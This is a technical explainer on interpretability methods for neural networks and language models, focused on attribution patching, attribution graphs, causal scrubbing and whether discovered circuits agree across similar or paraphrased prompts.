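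Which properties are found depends on the method. Dey and colleagues built an artificial layer of 28 edge detectors that varied in three known properties: the angle of the edge, its spacing, and which side was dark. Independent component analysis, a standard technique for separating mixed signals, recovered all three. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the most variation, missed the angle, and two other techniques recovered none. In the first two layers of a real image network, independent component analysis found every property the researchers expected, but they identified the properties by looking at generated images, which they admit is subjective.

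Chormai and colleagues choose directions by their relevance to the output. They rotate a layer's activations into new coordinates and back again, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and divide the coordinates into groups called subspaces. Let $a$ be the list of activations, $c$ the list of multipliers that turn them into contributions, and $U_k$ the matrix for subspace $k$. The contribution of the subspace is

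$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c).$$

The contributions have the same sum for every rotation. One of the researchers' methods divided the explanation of a "basketball" prediction into four parts, which they interpret as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Another separated the original explanation of an image from the part an attacker had added by slightly altering the image. The second result suggests that part of an explanation can remain recognisable even when the whole has changed.

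But using fewer directions doesn't automatically make explanations more stable. The output of the three-unit network is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$, so keeping only the direction $(1, 1, -1)/\sqrt{3}$ reproduces the output exactly at every input. It also reproduces the full gradient, including the jump from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. Keeping two neurons instead removes the jump but introduces an error. Stability therefore improved in the first example because of which part of the computation we left out, not because of the subset's size.

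For language models, researchers often replace neurons with sparse features, which a second network learns from the model's activations. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) proposes selecting important sparse features and then tracing them back to the input words. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such features may be more meaningful than neurons but also depend on the procedure that learned them. Neurons are part of the model itself, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that a small number of them can be enough for a circuit.

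### When two inputs share a subset

Once we have chosen a subset of units for each input, we can compare the subsets of two inputs. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both subsets divided by the number in either. Two random subsets that each contain 10 percent of the network's units have a similarity of about 0.05. If half of the units are inactive on both inputs and are never selected, the similarity expected by chance rises to about 0.11.

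The network can process two inputs differently even when their subsets of strongest units overlap completely. The two strongest units are $h_1$ and $h_2$ at both $(0.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$. They reproduce the output exactly for the first input, but give 1.8 instead of 1 for the second, because the omitted unit lowers the output by 0.8. A useful check must therefore also test whether the shared subset reproduces both outputs when the other units are set to zero. Even passing this check doesn't guarantee that the network responds to further changes in the same way, as $(0.49, 0.50)$ and $(0.51, 0.50)$ show.

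Two inputs may also share a subset only because they belong to the same class. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports that different classes have almost entirely separate pathways in the higher layers of image networks. Networks that kept only one class's units, with 90 percent fewer neurons in those layers, recognised 98.6 percent of that class's images but also wrongly accepted 11 percent of the others. With ten equally common classes, about half of the images they accepted would belong to other classes. The units for one class carry a lot of information about it, but two photographs of dogs could share them even if the network recognised one dog by its ears and the other by the grass. Overlap in earlier layers, or a comparison with other images of the same class, would be stronger evidence of similar processing.

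The choice of units also depends on the score used to rank them, especially among the weaker units. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked the neurons of a small language model in two ways, with and without the effects that pass through later layers of neurons. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final subset were in the top 35 of both. Changing the score replaced about two thirds of the longer list for the same inputs, so a difference of that size between two inputs is hard to interpret unless the same score produced both lists.

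## Do the units selected in language models agree across similar prompts?

"The book on the table" needs a singular verb, and so does "The key near the door". If a language model handles both prompts the same way, the circuits researchers find for them should overlap. In practice, the overlap depends heavily on how researchers score the units and what they count as a unit.

Current language models are mostly transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP blocks, each with thousands of neurons, process every position separately. Each component reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. A circuit can be a set of components, neurons or edges (the connections through which one component uses another's output). Most studies use tasks with one short answer, such as choosing between a singular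 and a plural verb, or indirect object identification, where the model has to complete "Anna and Ben went out, and Anna gave a book to" with "Ben".

### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures a unit's effect by comparing a clean prompt, such as "The book on the table", with a corrupted one, such as "The books on the table". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt but replace one unit's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. They then record the change in a measure $L$ of the output, such as the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. Testing $k$ units on $n$ prompts takes on the order of $nk$ runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out.

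Attribution patching estimates the same effect from a gradient. With $a_u$ for the activation of unit $u$, $x$ for the clean prompt and $x'$ for the corrupted one, the score is

$$\big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_u}.$$

Scoring all the units takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. Apart from its sign, each score is gradient times input for an internal unit, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores edges the same way. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that EAP did better than a method based on actual patching, though not because its estimates were especially accurate.

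The estimate fails where the output is flat, as the gradient does at $(1, 0.5)$ in the three-unit network. A variant called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses five points.

According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026), EAP-IG can still rank units in the wrong order because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in a unit's activation, as if the activation had changed at a steady rate. Suppose the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and the output is $y_1^2 + 0.9\,y_2$, where $y_1 = x^2$ and $y_2 = x$. Patching $y_1$ lowers the output by 1 and patching $y_2$ lowers it by 0.9, but EAP-IG scores them 2/3 and 0.9. The paper's method, CEAP, uses conductance instead, which weights each gradient by how much the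 activation changed at that step, and gives scores of 1 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gets the order right when the output is a sum of separate branches.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes a model's computation on a single prompt. Its method replaces the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to approximate them using sparse features, and adds error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear (rakaar, *Paper of the Day*). These direct effects make up the attribution graph. The program *circuit-tracer* computes them from every active feature, error node and input token (a word or word fragment) to every other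 feature and to the output.

Such a graph can be very large, so it needs pruning. One way is to remove the nodes with the least influence on the output first. Each edge into a node gets a share, which is its absolute weight divided by the sum of the absolute weights of all edges into that node. A node's influence is the product of the shares along each path from it to the output, added up over all such paths. The share of influence that originates in error nodes indicates how much of the computation the features don't account for.

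In the three-unit network at $(0.51, 0.50)$, the units' effects on the output are 0.51, 0.50 and $-0.01$. The third unit has 1 percent of the influence, so pruning removes it first. At $(1, 1)$ the effects are 1, 1 and $-1$, so each unit has a third of the influence. A graph pruned for the first input would omit the third unit, which matters a great deal at the second.

The frozen attention creates a similar difficulty. A graph shows how the model used the words it attended to, but not why it attended to them, and the attention may differ on another prompt. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing the model's steps.

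### Resampled prompts

To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers usually average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. They patched the edges of the language model GPT-2 small one by one. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Some of the disagreement between prompts is therefore real, and EAP's approximation adds more.

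They then extracted circuits repeatedly from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one experiment they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed. In others they generated new prompts or paraphrased the existing ones. In the table, overlap is the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of circuits, and error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

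| Change to the prompts | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Newly generated | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.56 share about 72 percent of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its similarity under resampling is at least 0.8.

They infer from the table that the mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise. But two freshly generated datasets should differ about as much as two resampled ones of the same size, so the gap probably comes from other differences between the experiments. For example, they didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, and one Llama model's circuits had errors of about 0.75 on that task. Leaving that task out lowers the average error in the last row.

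Many of the circuits also match the full model poorly. For indirect object identification in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits contained between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Disagreement between such circuits is evidence about the method, but it is only weak evidence about whether the model processes the prompts differently.

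CEAP reduces the disagreement between circuits that comes from how edges are scored. Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and found that the four CEAP circuits overlapped with one another about as much as, or more than, the four from EAP-IG. Both methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP didn't improve consistency by choosing irrelevant edges.

### Paraphrased prompts

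Changing the form of the sentence had a much larger effect in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost no overlap between circuits in different groups. The prompts also clustered by template on two other tasks and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

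These results needn't contradict the overlap of 0.80 in the table above. Suppose half the prompts rely on one set of edges and half on another. Two large samples of these prompts will give nearly the same average scores, and so nearly the same circuit, although that circuit describes neither half. Agreement between averaged circuits is therefore weak evidence that the individual prompts use the same circuit.

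*Beyond Patching* (2026) averages earlier, over five paraphrases of each prompt before it selects units, to suppress the effects of particular wordings. This should make the selection steadier, but it can hide real differences between phrasings. If a unit raises the right answer's score in one phrasing and lowers it equally in another, the two effects cancel in the average.

Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. In one example, they patched a circuit from one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model became more likely to choose a singular verb. Transfer can therefore fail badly, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

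Measuring whether a circuit transfers requires some care too. Wu and colleagues define the unfaithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$\left|\,1 - \frac{Q_C}{Q}\,\right|,$$

where $Q$ is how much $L$ changes between the corrupted and clean prompts in the full model, and $Q_C$ is the same change with only the circuit responding. For one prompt this was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 when they added more. They trace most extreme values to a small $Q$. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the unfaithfulness is 5. If the changes are 0.5 and 0.4, it is only 0.2, although the circuit is off by 0.1 instead of 0.05. The plain difference between $Q_C$ and $Q$ is a safer way to compare the fit on two prompts.

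### Components, neurons and features

Li and Subramani tested whether agreement depends on the size of the units, using six tasks, including addition and science questions, and five models with up to 4 billion parameters. They scored the units with EAP-IG and with RelP, a relative of attribution patching that uses different rules for the backward pass. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10 percent of units as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the units that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits. "Reuse" is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. "Specificity" is how much more accuracy a task loses when they disable its own circuit than when they disable another task's.

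| Units and scoring method | Median reuse, % | Specificity, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components agree very well across prompts, but mostly because the same components matter for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. This agreement resembles that of an explanation that stays the same whatever the input. Neurons do distinguish the tasks, but few of them recur from prompt to prompt. The unreliable ranking of weak neurons may explain some of this low reuse, but neurons were reused far less than components at every circuit size that Li and Subramani tried.

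The scoring method mattered even more than the task. At the component level, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits from two different tasks. Circuits for two prompts are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both.

Prompts can also use the same component in different ways. Franco's *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the signals that components send to one another during indirect object identification. The circuits of individual prompts formed clusters, and attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. The model reused components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. This qualifies a result from Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, highlighted in Willison's *Tracing the thoughts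 of a large language model*, that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits.

In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits of sparse features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so sparse features may not be a good compromise between components and neurons.

Features also depend on the dictionary, the list of features that the second network has learned. Training that network again may produce a different list. Li and Subramani mention this inconsistency as a reason for caution about feature circuits, along with features that split or absorb one another. For example, one dictionary might have a single feature for fruit, and another might have separate features for citrus fruit and berries. A prompt about lemons and one about raspberries would share a feature in the first dictionary but not in the second, although the language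 model is the same. A claim that two prompts share features is therefore more convincing if it also holds with a retrained dictionary.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train the language model itself with most of its weights at zero, which makes its circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues tested whether this forces models trained to write code to use one circuit for every phrasing of a task. They used two tasks: closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and choosing between "else" and "elif". The models used different circuits for different templates.

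The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but the overlap between the two tasks rose by a comparable amount. Wu and colleagues suggest that sparser models may use the same neurons for several purposes rather than merge the circuits for one task. Chance could also contribute. If sparse training leaves fewer edges to choose from, circuits of a fixed size contain a larger share of them and will overlap more even if they share no mechanism.

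### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two circuits can differ even when the model worked the same way. For example, at $(1, 1)$ in the three-unit network, either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone reproduces the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without error, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, because the data don't determine a unique answer.

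Méloux and colleagues tested a larger model on completing a prompt with a later year than the one the prompt mentions. Two settings of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, yet their errors were 0.20 and 0.19. Méloux and colleagues caution that instability alone doesn't prove non-identifiability, since more data or better estimates might remove some of the instability.

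Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether different circuits were interchangeable. The models had to copy a sequence. After seeing "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C", a model should continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, using ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so hardly changes the output.

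In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average similarity between two circuits was only 0.385 when they came from the same band and 0.366 when they came from different bands. But on a new sample of prompts from their own band, circuits were on average 99 to 102 percent as accurate as on the original sample, depending on the model, so the missing edges were evidently replaceable.

Circuits found on words in one frequency band also worked well on words in other bands, though not perfectly. In the largest model, circuits found on common words reached 72 percent accuracy on rare words, while circuits found on rare words reached 92 percent on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words.

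They describe the edges specific to one band as helping all bands almost equally. In the largest model, adding these edges to the ones shared by every condition raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. But the added edges probably include everything outside the shared set, not only the edges unique to one band, because in all five models the gain on the same band equals the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit. So the experiment is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but not that the unique edges do the same job.

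Bayat Makou and colleagues strengthened their conclusion with a control experiment. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the rules used different components. The same tests detected this difference, so the tests can find separate mechanisms when they exist. They don't cover differences within a component, such as the signals that Franco traced.

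Accuracy also depends on whether the evaluation keeps only the selected edges or, as some do, all the outgoing connections of every selected component. In the largest model, keeping all the connections raised accuracy by 85 percentage points for the edges shared by every condition. Such an evaluation could make almost any two circuits seem interchangeable.

### Swapping activations between prompts

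*Causal scrubbing* tests more directly whether a model uses a unit in the same way on two prompts. The researcher states a hypothesis about what each unit computes. Two inputs are equivalent at a unit if, under the hypothesis, the unit represents the same thing for both. The test replaces the unit's activation on one input with its activation on an equivalent input, and does the same throughout the network. Units that don't matter under the hypothesis can take their activations from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

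The inputs $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.9)$ are equivalent at $h_3$, which is 0.1 for both, so swapping it changes nothing. They aren't equivalent at $h_1$, because giving the first input the second's value of 0.2 lowers the output from 1 to 0.3. The hypothesis that $h_3$ doesn't matter fails if the inputs vary enough. For example, replacing the $h_3$ value of $(0.51, 0.50)$ with the 0.8 from $(0.9, 0.9)$ lowers the output from 1 to 0.21. But among inputs whose sum is between 1 and 1.02, swapping $h_3$ changes the output by at most 0.02. Whether two explanations can both leave out $h_3$ depends on the range of inputs they have to cover.

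*Causal scrubbing* measures success as the share of loss recovered, where loss is the average error of the model's predictions:

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

$L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. If the three losses are 2.2 (random), 0.7 (scrubbed) and 0.2 (model), the hypothesis recovers 75 percent.

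The test uses activations from other inputs because zeros and averages may be unlike anything the later units normally receive. Suppose the model uses unit A but switches to unit B whenever A is zero. Setting A to zero doesn't hurt the model's performance, so A appears unimportant. Replacing A's activation with one from another input doesn't trigger the switch, so it reveals that A matters.

The result also depends on whether the unimportant units all take their replacement activations from the same input. If two units always cancel each other, replacing both activations with those from one other input leaves the output unchanged, but using a different input for each unit may change it. Using different inputs therefore tests a more specific hypothesis.

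Because the score is an average, a hypothesis can pass even when the swaps change individual predictions. A swap that raises the loss on one prompt by 0.1 and lowers it on another by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged. Explaining two particular prompts therefore requires comparing their outputs directly. A hypothesis can also pass without being informative. *Causal scrubbing* notes that a lookup table of the model's outputs would pass, and presents the method as a way to check explanations rather than find them.

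### Coordinates and the single input

All these comparisons require a choice of units, which for a hidden layer means a choice of coordinates. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post in defence of integrated gradients, argues that attributions should not depend on this choice. It adds a fifth axiom to the usual four. Under this axiom, if the coordinates are rotated so that one of them points along the activation vector, measured from the baseline, that coordinate should receive the entire attribution. The others should receive none because they are not active.

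The four usual axioms allow any method that averages gradients along paths on which no coordinate reverses direction. Apollo Research sketches a proof that the fifth axiom allows only the straight path, which gives integrated gradients. The straight path is the same in every coordinate system. Shapley values instead switch on one coordinate at a time, so they depend on the choice of coordinates. For the activation vector $(1, 1)$, they use the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which the network may never produce. If one coordinate axis ran along the diagonal, they would use neither point.

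The axiom suits the residual stream better than it suits neurons. Neurons are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because a ReLU acts on each one separately, and rotating the layer just before the ReLU changes what the network computes.

For a single input, coordinate independence allows a trivial explanation in which the direction of the activation vector accounts for the whole output, whatever the network does. The three units have activations $(0.9, 0.2, 0.1)$ at $(0.9, 0.2)$ and $(0.2, 0.9, 0.1)$ at $(0.2, 0.9)$. Each vector's direction completely explains the output for its own input, but the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.43. In the discussion below the post, Apollo Research's researchers reply that treating every activation vector as its own feature is clearly nonsense. Understanding how a network generalises requires finding a small set of directions that it reuses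 for many inputs. In the three-unit network, $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$ equals 1 throughout the flat region, but one input is not enough to single out this combination.

A commenter objected that some phenomena are specific to particular cases and disappear in averages. Apollo Research combines attributions across prompts by squaring them, averaging and taking the square root, which at least prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling. If a connection scores 1 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the rest, the plain average is 0.01, but this method gives 0.1. Apollo adds that a low enough threshold would keep such rare connections. But the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

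The choice of baseline is an unsolved problem in their approach. If each layer's baseline is its average activation, one layer's baseline doesn't produce the next layer's. For example, a ReLU unit that receives $-1$ and $1$ equally often has an average input of 0, which would give an activation of 0, but its average activation is 0.5. Scores for successive layers then measure changes from incompatible baselines.

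Another commenter questioned completeness itself, seeing no sensible way to achieve it and no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline, which integrated gradients include. The researchers answered that scores need some bound to count as attributions. The objection has some merit for choosing a circuit, because the decision to drop a unit depends on the effect of removing it, and those effects needn't add up to the output. Integrated gradients still need fewer runs when there are many connections to score. Testing every pair of features in two layers of $d$ features takes about $d^2$ runs, while integrated gradients need about $d$ times the number of steps.

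### Using one prompt's circuit to explain another

A circuit found on one prompt can explain the model's behaviour on another if it reproduces that behaviour and its units play the same roles there. To test the first condition, a researcher can run the second prompt while holding every edge outside the circuit at its value from a corrupted version of that prompt. The output should stay close to the full model's in absolute terms. To test the second condition, the researcher can swap the activations of supposedly equivalent units between the two prompts, which should leave both outputs nearly unchanged.

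A circuit can work on a new prompt without matching that prompt's own circuit. In the largest Pythia model, two circuits from the same band shared only about 56 percent of their edges but still worked on new samples, so requiring a match would reject many usable explanations. A match isn't sufficient either, because circuits made of whole components can match even for unrelated tasks. A circuit from an unrelated task is therefore a useful control. If it reproduces the new prompt's behaviour as well as the original circuit does, the original circuit is weak evidence of what the two prompts have in common.

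The evidence for reusing a circuit is strongest when the sentence keeps its form and only the words change, as in the copying task. A new template needs its own test, because the circuits for the two templates may barely overlap and an intervention may have the opposite effect. Even if the circuit passes, it is only one sufficient description of how the model handles the two prompts, and another set of edges might work equally well.
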